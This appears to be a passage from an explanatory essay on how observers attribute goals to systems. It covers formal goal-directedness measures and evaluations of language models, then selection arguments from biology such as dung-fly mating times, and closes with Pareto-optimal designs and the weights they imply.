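A thermostat on its own does not pass the test, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. Its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its designers does pass. The same applies to programs trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy to earn more reward. The policy no longer changes after training, so it generally fails, but the training process passes.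 Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them, though they admit that having to include this process may seem inconvenient.

### Scoring predictions against chance

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score how much a goal helps to predict a system's behaviour, rather than giving a yes-or-no answer about whether it has goals. The observer has to specify which choices to examine and which utility function to test. The observer must also be able to run different policies in the same environment, so records of past behaviour aren't enough.

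He first constructs a range of predictors, from very incompetent to perfect. Each reaches a certain average utility and is otherwise as random as possible, so it assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its level of success. For a single choice, such a predictor gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β is 0 for random behaviour and grows with competence. The observer picks the predictor q that best fits the system and calculates

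score = E[ Σ ( ln q(a) − ln(1/n) ) ].

Here a is the action the system takes and n is the number of options it has. The sum runs over all its decisions, and E is the average over the situations and actions that the system's policy produces. The second term is what a uniform guess would achieve.

Take a mouse that sees whether the cheese is on the left or on the right and goes towards it 90% of the time. The best predictor also gives the cheese a 90% chance, so the score is

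0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + ln 2 ≈ 0.37 nats.

A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always goes towards the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Going the wrong way one time in ten lowers the score by nearly half, to 0.37. A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because knowing where the cheese is helps just as much in predicting what it does. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such scores a minus sign. Multiplying all utilities by the same number doesn't change the score, and a goal that the system can't affect always scores 0. Longer tasks allow higher scores, since ten perfect choices between two options give 6.9 nats, so scores from tasks of different lengths aren't directly comparable.

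An observer with no particular goal in mind can search through many utility functions and keep the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried both this search and scoring against the environment's own reward, on a grid of four rows by ten columns with a cliff along the top row and a wind that pushes the walker towards it 30% of the time. Scored against the environment's reward, the best policy got 37.8 nats when the goal was one square, and 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 when it was two, three and four squares. Wider goals are easier, and when many policies do well on a goal, doing well is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The search gave between 32 and 36 nats for every goal width, because the walker always made for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the environment's reward did. The search can miss good candidates. For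 the one-square goal it averaged 34.3 nats, less than the 37.8 from the known reward.

Errors reduced the scores sharply. A walker that took a random step one time in ten scored only 2.4 on the known reward, probably because the predictors assign lower probability to mistakes that lose more reward, while this walker was as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else. The agents that Orseau and colleagues consider make all errors equally often, so the same walker would probably have done better in their test. Both tests measure how well behaviour fits a goal combined with an assumption about how the system falls short of it.

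The four tests each give a different result for the thermostat. It is a borderline case for Orseau and colleagues. It is consistent in Biehl and Virgo's sense if the observer attributes to it a world in which its sensor shows the temperature exactly. With room temperature as the target, it should score close to the maximum on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. Considered apart from its designers, it is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. The high score is enough for someone predicting what the thermostat will do tomorrow, but someone about to replace the heater needs to know that the thermostat won't adapt.

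### Tests on language models

Measuring a language model's goal-directedness by the text it produces would not reveal much. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some goal about its own actions, which is the vacuous utility function again. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead give the model a goal and ask how much of its ability it uses to reach it:

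goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, whose heights are random between 5 and 10 cm. Towers of two blocks picked at random average 15 cm, and towers of the two tallest average 16.25 cm. If the model can measure well enough to average 16 cm but its towers average only 15.5 cm (both figures are invented), its goal-directedness is 0.5, because it achieves half of the 1 cm gain over random picking that its measuring ability allows. The score drops only when the model measures less well than it can, so errors it can't avoid don't count against it.

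To estimate full ability, Everitt and colleagues tested each part of the task separately. They asked the model to estimate the height of one block from noisy measurements, which it could repeat without limit, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks it judged tallest. In a second task, the model had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while a random action replaced one in five of its own and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all of this with measuring the blocks.

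Researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. Most did not use their full ability, even on tasks this small. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. They seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring, but the gap was too small to be certain. Models often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Prompts that urged them to try harder helped only somewhat.

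These results have several limitations. If a model also made too little effort on the separate parts, the test would underestimate its ability and so overestimate its goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues also excluded runs that the model failed to finish, and left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies. They queried the models in March and April 2025, and later models may well behave differently.

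A system may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability, so *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) first tested what its agent could do and then altered the agent's environment. Changes that left the task equally difficult did not disturb the agent's behaviour, and it coped with goals that required reaching something else first. But irrelevant features that resembled a goal affected it. A system that pursued only the goal would ignore them, so this is some evidence that the agent follows a cruder rule, such as "head for whatever looks like a goal".

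*Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined how often models mentioned their goal in 946 plans they wrote while playing Risk, a board game about conquering territories. Gemini explicitly mentioned the final objective in 58.5% of its plans, compared with 3.1% for Claude, 1.4% for Kimi and 0.4% for GPT-5.1. Gemini's share rose from 39.8% when it held fewer than ten territories to 100% when it held twenty or more.

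Across all the models, turns whose plans named the goal gained 5.2 territories on average, and other turns gained 4.1. This doesn't show that naming the goal helps, because Gemini probably wrote most of the plans that named it, and it did so more often when it was already winning. Moves can also serve the goal when the plan doesn't mention it, just as a driver can head for a destination without mentioning it at every junction.

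All these studies set the goal in advance. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose which goals to pursue. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept exploiting the first solution they found or performed surprisingly poorly, and separate runs of the same model varied little. An observer who assumes that a model will choose the goals a person would choose may therefore test the wrong goals.

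### Whether the result depends on the observer's choices

In one of the trajectories that Orseau and colleagues tested, a triangle heads for a magenta balloon and then turns towards a green one. Describing these moves as the work of a device takes 64.5 nats, while describing them as the work of an agent with a single fixed goal takes 92.1, so the device explanation fits much better. If the observer allows agents to change their goal occasionally, the agent description of the same moves takes only 30.3 nats, and the agent explanation fits much better.

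*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel et al., 2025) argues that whether a system counts as an agent unavoidably depends on how we describe it. We first have to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, and most agents allow several plausible boundaries. We also have to choose the variables that describe causes and effects, and in some cases one plausible choice yields an agent while another yields none. MacDermott and colleagues had already made a similar criticism of *Discovering Agents*, whose procedure finds an agent in the mouse example only if someone has first labelled certain variables as "mechanisms". The boundary also matters for a common reinforcement learning design in which one component, the critic, advises another, the actor. Kenton and colleagues find two agents when they model the components separately and one when they use a coarser model.

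Rajcic and Søgaard conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively". They don't think looking inside the system avoids the problem, because methods that search for goals in internal states rest on their own assumptions. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

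The best reply is to accept that the score depends on the observer's choices and to reinterpret what it measures. MacDermott and colleagues treat their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about a system's goal-directedness. A train passenger's speed also depends on whether it is measured from the train or the platform, but once the observer specifies which, others can check the figure. Similarly, two observers who agree on the options, the target and the class of utility functions should get the same score for the same policy.

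Choosing the frame gives an observer only limited control over the conclusion. As long as he keeps the same list of options, a system that chooses among them uniformly at random scores 0 for every utility function. He can also compare systems fairly by fixing the frame before testing them, as Everitt and colleagues did when they gave all eight models the same tasks.

This reply seems to work well against the claim that scores are arbitrary, but it means giving up on proving that a goal is absent. If a system steadily pursues something the observer did not think to include, its score may be misleadingly low, and better data on the included variables won't reveal the mistake.

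## Why selection and engineering produce systems that goals describe

A high score on one of these tests shows that a goal fits a system. It doesn't explain why goals fit so many clams, chess programs and thermostats and so few rocks. The usual explanation is that some process selected the clams and the thermostats for what they do. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. Several variants of a system exist, and they behave differently.
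2. Some process keeps or copies the variants that do better by a certain standard.
3. The variants it keeps go on behaving as they did, or their copies do.
4. The process runs for long enough, in stable enough circumstances, for good variants to turn up and replace the rest.
5. The survivors therefore act roughly as the standard requires.
6. Someone who knows the standard and the circumstances can therefore predict what the survivors will do without looking inside them.

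An engineer's testing fits this pattern. Take the machine that balances a pole, with a penalty of 3 for squared tilt and 1 for squared effort, and suppose its engineer can't calculate the best gain. She builds controllers with different gains, measures the total penalty for each, keeps the one with the lowest, makes small changes to it and tests again. A gain of 2 gives a penalty of 3.5, a gain of 4 gives 3.17 and a gain of 3 gives 3, so she ends up near 3. An observer who knows only the penalty function can predict that. But the penalty hardly changes near the best gain. If she can't detect differences of less than 3%, she may stop anywhere between 2.5 and 3.7, so the observer can predict behaviour most precisely where mistakes greatly increase the penalty.

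In natural selection the standard is fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring an organism can expect to leave. Nobody applies this standard; organisms with more offspring contribute more to the next generation, and their offspring tend to resemble them. The engineer had a written cost function, but natural selection can preserve a good design even though nothing represents what is good about it. *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (Dennett, 2009) takes its title from a nineteenth-century critic who complained that, on Darwin's theory, one could make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett accepts this as a description of the theory.

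Dennett had earlier distinguished an easy and a hard answer to why the intentional stance works. The easy answer is that evolution designed people to believe what they ought to believe and want what they ought to want. He called it true, brief and "strikingly uninformative", because it leaves out how the machinery in people's heads produces their behaviour. The hard answer would explain that, but in 1981 he said that nobody had it. For a thermostat, anyone can find the hard answer by taking off the cover. The six steps above only expand the easy answer, but they make it more informative, because each premise can fail and an observer can use its failure to work out where to expect bad predictions.

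The argument also justifies expecting a system that has acted sensibly so far to keep doing so. Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, compares this expectation to seeing one corner of a sheet of paper on which the ink marks resemble the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. The resemblance is a reason to expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of Stockholm only if somebody drew the marks as a map. Likewise, a few sensible actions are a tiny part of everything a rational agent would do, and they support predictions about the rest only if something shaped the system to act sensibly.

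Millikan also points out that selection favors animals that do well, whether or not they are rational. Tortoises have outlasted nearly every other large animal by growing shells and pulling their heads in. Crocodiles and alligators grow up to twelve feet long with brains, as she puts it, no bigger than a peanut. All of these animals get by on a few simple tricks and need not notice much about their situation. An observer can often predict their behavior by assuming that they aim to survive, but only because the tricks work well, and would be wrong to think that a tortoise weighs its options.

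### Three uses of "goal" in biology

In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) distinguishes three ways biologists talk about goals. The selection argument directly supports only one of them.

Some biologists apply the word to any process that reliably reaches an endpoint. A tadpole turns into a frog, a salmon returns to the stream where it hatched, and the human body keeps the water content of its blood at about 90%. Each process can reach its endpoint by different routes and despite disturbances. Okasha doubts that they have much else in common, since knowing how a salmon finds its stream reveals nothing about how a tadpole becomes a frog. A marble also rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any starting point, and he thinks no definition based on behaviour alone has excluded the marble while keeping the other examples. He suspects that the biological processes may be united by how they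 strike people, unless each turns out to involve an internal representation of its endpoint.

Students of animal behaviour often call behaviour goal-directed only if the animal has a mental representation of what it is after. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson's test is to teach a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting from habit. Behaviour can appear to involve such a representation when it doesn't. *Portia* spiders make detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, and they seem to survey the route before setting off. Okasha reports experiments which found that the spiders were following a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view.

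Evolutionary biologists treat an organism's traits as its means of achieving fitness. They may say that a female rat kills her malformed young because she knows they won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on them. They may also say that a worker honeybee eats other workers' eggs because she wants the colony to raise the queen's offspring instead. For Okasha, the bee's "goal" is what her behaviour evolved to achieve. He doesn't think she really wants anything, and the goal may have no counterpart in her nervous system.

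The selection argument supports this evolutionary use, which can differ from the others. Some freshwater plankton move up and down during the day, keeping the light around them roughly constant, as experimenters can confirm with lamps. The benefit probably comes from something that goes along with light, such as avoiding predators. Someone who knows the benefit can predict what the plankton will do in a lake, but predicting what they will do in a tank with a lamp requires knowing that they respond to light.

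Biologists could avoid talk of an organism's goals by saying only what each trait is for. Okasha thinks this would leave out a further claim, which he calls unity of purpose: the organism's traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal. This is usually true, but not always. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a version of the X chromosome that destroys all sperm carrying a Y, so they produce far fewer sperm. Suppose, for illustration, that such a male has only 80% as many offspring as a normal male. A normal X chromosome gets into half of a male's offspring, but this one gets into all of them, so it leaves 80 copies for every 50 that a normal X leaves. It therefore spreads even though the males that carry it have fewer offspring. A biologist can't explain the dead sperm by what the fly is trying to achieve.

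Parasites can have a similar effect. An ant infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* climbs to the top of a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself there, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs the ant to be eaten to complete its life cycle. Most of what the ant does still serves its own survival, so an observer would have to attribute two incompatible goals to it. Okasha thinks that describing organisms as having goals often works because they have evolved ways to suppress most conflicts among their own genes.

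### Connecting selection with maximisation

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to give this way of talking a mathematical basis. Okasha quotes Grafen's description of an organism's evolved features as an instrument that it uses "in pursuit of a maximand", the quantity it is trying to maximise. For social behaviour this is usually inclusive fitness, which also counts the organism's effects on its relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness.

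The difficulty is that the theory of natural selection concerns changes in the frequencies of genes and doesn't mention maximising. Grafen starts from the Price equation. If parents pass on their genes fairly, a gene's frequency changes from one generation to the next by

Cov(w, p) / average w.

In this equation, w is an individual's number of offspring, and p is the fraction of the individual's copies at that place in the genome that are this gene. The covariance, Cov, is positive if individuals with more of the gene tend to have more offspring. For example, suppose a population reproduces by cloning, and the half with the gene averages 1.1 offspring each while the other half averages 1.0. The covariance is then 0.025, and the gene's frequency rises by 0.025 / 1.05, or about 2.4 percentage points.

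Grafen compares this with a problem in which each organism chooses whichever possible behaviour gives it the highest fitness. If every organism already behaves optimally, no gene can spread by changing the behaviour. Conversely, if no existing gene is spreading and no possible new one could, then every organism is behaving optimally.

Critics object that these links describe a state in which selection causes no further change, without showing that a population will reach it. This objection seems right. Grafen's result makes the conclusion of the selection argument precise, but biologists still have to measure whether a particular animal comes close to the optimum.

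### Predicting how long dung flies mate

Biologists have measured mating in the yellow dung fly in unusual detail. Males gather around fresh cowpats, seize females as they arrive, copulate with them, and guard them while they lay their eggs. The females nearly always carry sperm from earlier matings. The longer a male copulates, the more of this sperm he displaces, but each extra minute displaces less, and he could spend that time looking for another female. *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020) reviews five decades of attempts to predict when he should stop. Most of them use the number of eggs he fertilises per minute as the measure of success.

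In the simplest version, a male who copulates for t minutes fertilises a share 1 − e^(−ct) of the eggs, where c measures how fast he displaces his rivals' sperm. If finding and guarding a female takes him T minutes, his rate of success is

(1 − e^(−ct)) / (T + t).

This is highest when e^(ct) = 1 + c(T + t). Charnov and Parker (1995), in *Dimensionless invariants from foraging theory's marginal value theorem*, report that c times t is about 2.2 for males of all sizes, so the last male to mate fertilises about 89% of the eggs. For a copulation of 36 minutes, c is about 0.06 per minute. If T is 150 minutes (a round figure chosen to come close to the published prediction), the best copulation time is 42 minutes. If females were easier to find and T were 60 minutes, it would be 31 minutes.

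Parker and Stuart published a model of this kind in 1976. It predicted that males would copulate for 42 minutes, and the average male copulates for about 36. Biologists had interrupted matings to find out how many eggs a male fertilises after a given time, and had estimated searching and guarding time from field observations. The model used these measurements and was not fitted to observed copulation times.

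The predicted 42 minutes was a sixth longer than the observed 36. But with the figures above, a male who stops at 36 minutes fertilises eggs only 0.7% more slowly than one who stops at 42, while a male who stops at 20 fertilises them 14% more slowly. Selection would therefore remove very short copulations much faster than it would correct a six-minute error, just as the engineer could rule out a gain of 1.5 more easily than one of 2.7.

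Later models also correctly predicted that larger males stop copulating earlier, because they transfer sperm faster and find females sooner. An early version, which assumed that a male's sperm went straight into the female's storage organs, predicted much longer copulations for the smallest males than anyone observed. Tissue studies and isotope labelling then showed that the sperm first enters another chamber. Simmons and colleagues report that a simulation of this route came close to the observed durations for males of every size.

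The evidence for revising the model came from the flies' anatomy, not their mating times. This counts against the suspicion that biologists simply revised the model until it fitted, though Parker, who built much of the theory, is an author of the review. The account of matings away from dung is weaker. These last about 10% longer, and the theory can predict either longer or shorter ones, depending on whether some males specialise in them.

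The prediction also depends on which goal we attribute to the animal. *On the copulation duration of the yellow dung fly (Scathophaga stercoraria)* assumes that males do as well as they can over a whole day with a limited supply of sperm, and predicts that larger males should copulate for longer. Simmons and colleagues report that larger males copulate for less time, so the observations favour one attributed goal over another.

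### How far selection optimises

Despite the success with dung flies, selection doesn't always produce the best available behaviour, because inheritance sometimes prevents it. Suppose a gene comes in two versions, A and a, and each individual has two copies. Individuals with AA have a fitness of 0.9, those with Aa have 1, and those with aa have 0.2. The sickle-cell gene works roughly like this where malaria is common, since one copy protects against malaria and two cause a severe disease.

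The best type can't take over, because Aa parents don't have only Aa children. On average, a quarter of their children are AA and a quarter are aa. If mating is random and a has frequency q, a copy of A finds itself in individuals with an average fitness of 0.9(1 − q) + q, and a copy of a in individuals with an average fitness of (1 − q) + 0.2q. The frequencies stop changing when these are equal, which gives

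q = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11.

At that point 79% of newborns are AA, 20% are Aa and about 1% are aa. The covariance in the Price equation is zero, although fitness still ranges from 0.2 to 1. A prediction that each newborn has the fittest combination, Aa, would be wrong four times out of five, and further selection on these two versions would not make it more accurate.

Chance also affects which genes spread, an effect biologists call drift. A new gene starts as a single copy and can easily disappear before its advantage matters. If each copy gives its carrier 1% more offspring, the gene still has only about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population. Harmful genes sometimes spread by luck. In a population of 50, a gene that reduces its carrier's number of offspring by 1% spreads through the whole population about a third as often as a gene with no effect. In a population of 1,000,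 it practically never does. The argument therefore works best for large populations and for behaviour that makes a large difference to fitness.

Many features of organisms have no purpose of their own. Blood is red because haemoglobin is red, and any purpose an observer gives for the redness will be invented. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin named such by-products spandrels, after the roughly triangular spaces left over where arches support a dome. They complained that when one explanation of a trait's benefits fails, biologists tend to look for another instead of asking whether the trait has any benefits. Millikan accepts that by-products exist but doubts that rational behaviour could be one. A frog might just possibly have acquired the right tongue-flick by accident, but responding well to a wide range of situations takes too many finely adjusted dispositions to be accidental.

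The best behaviour can also depend on what others do, which biologists call frequency dependence. Suppose two animals meet over food worth 2 units. Peaceful animals share it, and an aggressive one takes it all from a peaceful one. Two aggressive animals fight, and the winner gets the food while the loser is injured and loses 4 units. If everyone is peaceful, each animal gets 1 unit per meeting, but an aggressive one would get 2, so aggression spreads. It stops spreading when half the population is aggressive, and by then both types average only 0.5 units. Selection has left the animals worse off than when all were peaceful, although none could do better by changing its behaviour alone.

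An observer can still predict such a population, but has to work out what is best for each member given what the others are doing. For example, a male dung fly that left after copulating would save 16 minutes of guarding, which would benefit him if few other males were about. But in the usual crowd, another male would soon seize the female and displace his sperm.

### Whether selection produces rational believers

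The intentional stance attributes beliefs as well as goals, and Dennett's working rule is to attribute mostly true beliefs. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, reconstructs the evolutionary case for this from hints in Dennett's work, but rejects both of its premises. The first is that selection favours ways of reasoning that generally produce true beliefs, because true beliefs help an organism to cope. The second is that such ways of reasoning are rational. Together, the premises would imply that selection favours rational reasoning.

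Stich argues against the claim that selection favours true beliefs by describing experiments in which John Garcia and colleagues gave rats food or water with a distinctive taste and then made them ill with radiation. The rats avoided that taste after a single episode, and other researchers found the same effect when the illness came as much as twelve hours after the meal. Stich guesses, without claiming to know, that most illnesses in wild rats come from infections and not from food. If he is right, a rat that concludes "this food made me ill" is usually wrong. Selection could still favour the habit, because an occasional poisoning harms a rat more than passing up many safe meals.

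His point about selection is right, but the example doesn't show that the rat has a false belief. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the food was to blame, that eating poison again would do 100 units of harm, and that giving up a harmless food would do 5 (all invented numbers). The expected harm is then 20 from eating the food and 4 from avoiding it, so a perfectly rational rat with accurate probabilities would avoid it too. As with the clam, one action fits several combinations of beliefs and goals. Stich's answer is that selection could still produce reasoning that is usually wrong but right when mistakes would do the most harm. That is a problem for working out what the rat believes, but much less of one for predicting what it will eat.

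Vilarroya (2001), in *"Two" Many Optimalities*, argues that a trait can be the best one for fitness without being the best one for its task. Frogs flick their tongues at lead pellets as well as at flies, so their visual system is poorly designed as a fly detector. But building and running a system that could tell flies from pellets might reduce a frog's fitness more than swallowing a few pellets does. Vilarroya criticises cognitive scientists who work out how a mind should solve a problem and assume that evolution built it that way. An engineer faces the same choice whenever a better part costs more, so an observer has to include such trade-offs in the standard before predicting anything. Weighing several objectives against each other is a further problem.

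Stich's objection to the other premise is that a rule can usually give the right answer and still be irrational where it doesn't apply. One species of toad learns in a single trial to avoid a noxious millipede, yet it will swallow pellets rolled past it until it is too full to jump. People make similar mistakes. Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird showed students four half-covered cards and asked which they had to uncover to check whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. The answer is the card that shows a circle on the left and the card that shows no circle on the right. Only five of 128 students got it right. But 22 of 24 people solved a problem with the same logical structure when the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp.

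Dennett replied to Stich's criticisms in 1980. According to Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), which reprints an older paper, he conceded that he had left the link between evolution and rationality so open-ended that it was hard to argue against efficiently. Stich also reads the reply as suggesting that "rational" might mean whatever selection favours. That would make it true by definition that selection favours rationality, but an observer could no longer use logic and decision theory to work out what an animal ought to believe. He would have to study its body, surroundings and history in detail, which the intentional stance was supposed to make unnecessary.

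Dennett's more promising answer, in another paper that Stich quotes, is that people predict each other within a framework that assumes rationality, but correct their predictions with what they have learned about human weaknesses. Stich would drop that framework. He thinks people understand others by supposing that they are similar to themselves, including in the mistakes they make. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him the wrong change, for example, Stich immediately assumes that the boy is bad at sums, not that the boy has strange beliefs about coins or wants to cheat him.

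Stich's account seems better for predicting people's familiar errors, since we can't tell from the idea of rationality that the card problem is hard and the envelope problem easy. His method is less useful for a clam or a chess program, because they barely resemble the observer. To predict what they will do, the observer has to start from what they were designed or evolved to do, and then correct for the mistakes he finds.

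### When animals' choices look irrational

An agent with a fixed utility for each food can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Its choice between two foods also can't change when a third food that it doesn't want becomes available. Biologists have reported both kinds of inconsistency in foraging animals, including honeybees and grey jays. These findings look like direct evidence against the claim that selection produces systems that maximise something.

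Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and colleagues have replied that natural selection can favour such choices. An invented example shows how. A bird can eat from a sheltered bush with two berries or from an exposed bush with five, where a hawk kills it one time in ten. On an ordinary day it has an 80% chance of surviving the night after two berries and a 95% chance after five. The exposed bush gives it a total chance of

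0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855,

so it should take the risk. Now add a poor seed lying on the ground, which is worth less than either bush. Seeds like this start to fall a few hours before the trees drop many more, so the bird will probably find plenty to eat later. Its chances of surviving the night rise to 93% after two berries and 97% after five. The exposed bush now gives it 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.873, and it should choose the sheltered one.

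The bird never eats the seed, yet the seed's presence reverses the bird's choice between the bushes. This looks irrational to an observer who assumes that the bird assigns each bush a fixed value, but it can be predicted from the goal of surviving the night. Circular preferences can arise in the same way if different pairs of foods tend to occur in different conditions.

An observer could use this explanation to excuse any inconsistency by supposing that the extra option carries some information, so he needs independent evidence, as the biologists had for the dung flies' anatomy. Here he can check whether more food follows the first seeds. If it doesn't, the bird is making a mistake, and birds that ignored the seed would survive more often.

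## Non-dominated designs and the goals they imply

The engineer who tuned the pole balancer and the biologists who timed the dung flies each judged the alternatives by a single number. Most designs have to do well in several respects, and often nobody has decided how much weight to give each one. Under fairly mild conditions, a design that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another still behaves as if someone had chosen those weights.

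One design dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. A design is non-dominated, or Pareto-optimal, if no available alternative dominates it. Suppose a farmer can sow any of five varieties of bean in a field, and these are the harvests in tonnes:

| Variety | Wet year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 10 |
| D | 5 | 6 |
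| E | 9 | 3 |

B dominates D because it yields more in both kinds of year. None of the other four dominates another, since any design that yields more than another in one kind of year yields less in the other kind.

We can score each design by multiplying its wet-year harvest by a weight w between 0 and 1, multiplying its dry-year harvest by 1 − w, and adding the results. A scores 2 + 8w, B scores 7 whatever the weight, and C scores 10 − 8w. C is best if w is below 3/8, B if it is between 3/8 and 5/8, and A if it is above 5/8. E scores 3 + 6w, which is never the highest. It comes closest at w = 5/8, where it scores 6.75 and both A and B score 7.

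A farmer would still choose E from the five if he needed 3 tonnes in a dry year to feed his family and otherwise wanted the largest possible harvest in a wet year. But if he can divide the field, he can sow two thirds of it with A and one third with B and get 9 tonnes in a wet year and about 3.7 in a dry one, which beats E. So E is non-dominated only if he has to sow a single variety.

### Why the weights exist

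Dividing the field makes the set of achievable harvests convex, meaning it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. Choosing a variety at random has the same effect on average harvests. When the set is convex, every non-dominated design maximises some weighted sum of the scores, with no negative weights.

We can see why by plotting each design's wet-year harvest on the horizontal axis and its dry-year harvest on the vertical axis. Any point above and to the right of a non-dominated design would beat it in both kinds of year, so no achievable design lies in that region. The region and the achievable set are both convex, and two convex sets that don't overlap can always be separated by a straight line. This line must pass through the non-dominated design's point, because that point belongs to the achievable set and is the corner of the region.

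All points on a straight line in this plot have the same weighted sum of the two harvests. We can choose the signs of the weights so that the sum is larger on the side of the line containing the better region. Neither weight can then be negative. If the wet weight were negative, moving far enough to the right inside the better region would reduce the sum until we crossed the line, but the whole region lies on one side. Every achievable design lies on the line or on the opposite side from the better region, so none has a larger sum than the marked one. The same argument works for more than two scores, with a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart replacing the line.

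Conversely, a design that maximizes a weighted sum is non-dominated if every weight is positive, because any design that dominated it would have a larger sum. If a weight is zero, a dominated design can tie for the largest sum. For example, a sixth variety that yielded 10 tonnes in wet years and 1 in dry ones would tie with A for a farmer who gave dry years no weight, even though A dominates it.

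How precisely an observer can infer the weights depends on the design. From a field of B, the observer can infer only that w is between 3/8 and 5/8. From a field that is part A and part B, the observer can infer that w is exactly 5/8, but at that weight every division between A and B is equally good, so knowing w doesn't help predict how much of each the farmer will sow.

### How a budget shapes the choice

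Designs conflict in this way because resources are limited. Suppose a bean plant has a fixed amount of sugar for its roots. It puts a share x into shallow roots, which catch rain, and the rest into deep roots, which reach water in a drought. Suppose also that returns diminish, with yields of 10√x in wet years and 10√(1 − x) in dry ones. If we plot wet-year yield against dry-year yield, the best designs form a quarter circle. An even split yields about 7.1 tonnes in both kinds of year. For each pair of weights on the two yields, exactly one split is best. If the weights are 0.6 for wet years and 0.4 for dry ones, the best plant puts about 69% of its sugar into shallow roots.

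If returns increase instead, so that the yields are 10x² and 10(1 − x)², an even split yields only 2.5 tonnes in each kind of year, while half a field of each specialist yields 5. A farmer should then sow specialists, and only one kind unless he weights the years equally. An observer who sees a field of wet-year specialists learns only that the farmer gives wet years a weight of at least one half.

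A plant with unlimited sugar could grow both kinds of root to full size. It would be best for every pair of weights, so an observer couldn't tell from its roots which years mattered. A system's limits make it fall short of its goals, but they also force it to make trade-offs that an observer can use to infer those goals.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, makes a similar point about a hospital administrator who has $100 million to spend and cares only about how many lives he saves. He can buy a dialysis machine for $100,000 that saves three lives, a liver transplant for $1 million that saves one, or $10,000 of hygiene training for nurses that saves a hundred. If he saves as many lives as the money allows, his purchases fit a single price per life, with every option below that price accepted and every option above it rejected. He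 need not have such a price in mind, and may find the idea offensive. If he accepts everything below $500,000 per life, rejects everything above $600,000 and has no options in between, any price in that range fits.

Yudkowsky admits that this can fail when items are large. An administrator with $4 million left can't take an offer to save fifteen lives for $5 million, and may have to settle for saving eight with the money he has. He can't buy four fifths of an operating theatre, so the best set of purchases may not fit any single price, and E fits no weights for the same reason.

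### Trade-offs in living things

Natural selection also removes dominated designs if it is strong enough to outweigh chance. *Evolutionary Tradeoffs between Economy and Effectiveness in Biological Homeostasis Systems* (2013) applies this to systems that keep some quantity in the body steady and must balance two tasks. If one version of such a system performs both tasks better than another, it gives its carrier higher fitness, and the other version should vanish from the population. The remaining versions form the Pareto front. On it, the curves of equal performance for the two tasks just touch, because wherever they cross, some small change would improve performance on both.

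Biologists can calculate the front by assuming only that fitness rises with performance at each task. They don't need to know by how much, because that affects only which point on the front selection favours. Non-domination is therefore a weaker and safer assumption than the single measure of success in the dung fly models, but it predicts only a range of designs rather than one copulation time.

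Biologists can also predict the shape of the front if performance at each task depends only on how far a design is from the ideal one for that task. A finch's beak, for example, can't be ideal both for cracking seeds and for picking out insects. Suppose two measurements describe a beak, and the ideal is (0, 0) for seeds and (10, 0) for insects. A beak at (4, 3) is 5 units from the seed ideal and about 6.7 from the insect ideal. A beak at (4, 0) is 4 units from the seed ideal and 6 from the insect ideal, so it does both jobs better. The only non-dominated beaks lie on the straight line between the two ideals.

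With a third job the line becomes a triangle, because any point outside the triangle is farther from all three corners than the nearest point inside it. *ParTIpy*, which describes software for finding such shapes in biological data, credits this prediction to Shoval and colleagues. According to *Pareto optimality, economy–effectiveness trade-offs and ion channel degeneracy* (2022), four jobs should give a tetrahedron, however many traits biologists measure.

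We can infer the weights from a design's position on the front. If performance falls with the square of the distance from the ideal, the best beak is the weighted average of the two ideals, so a beak at (4, 0) implies a weight of 0.6 on seeds. If performance fell differently with distance, the same beak would imply different weights.

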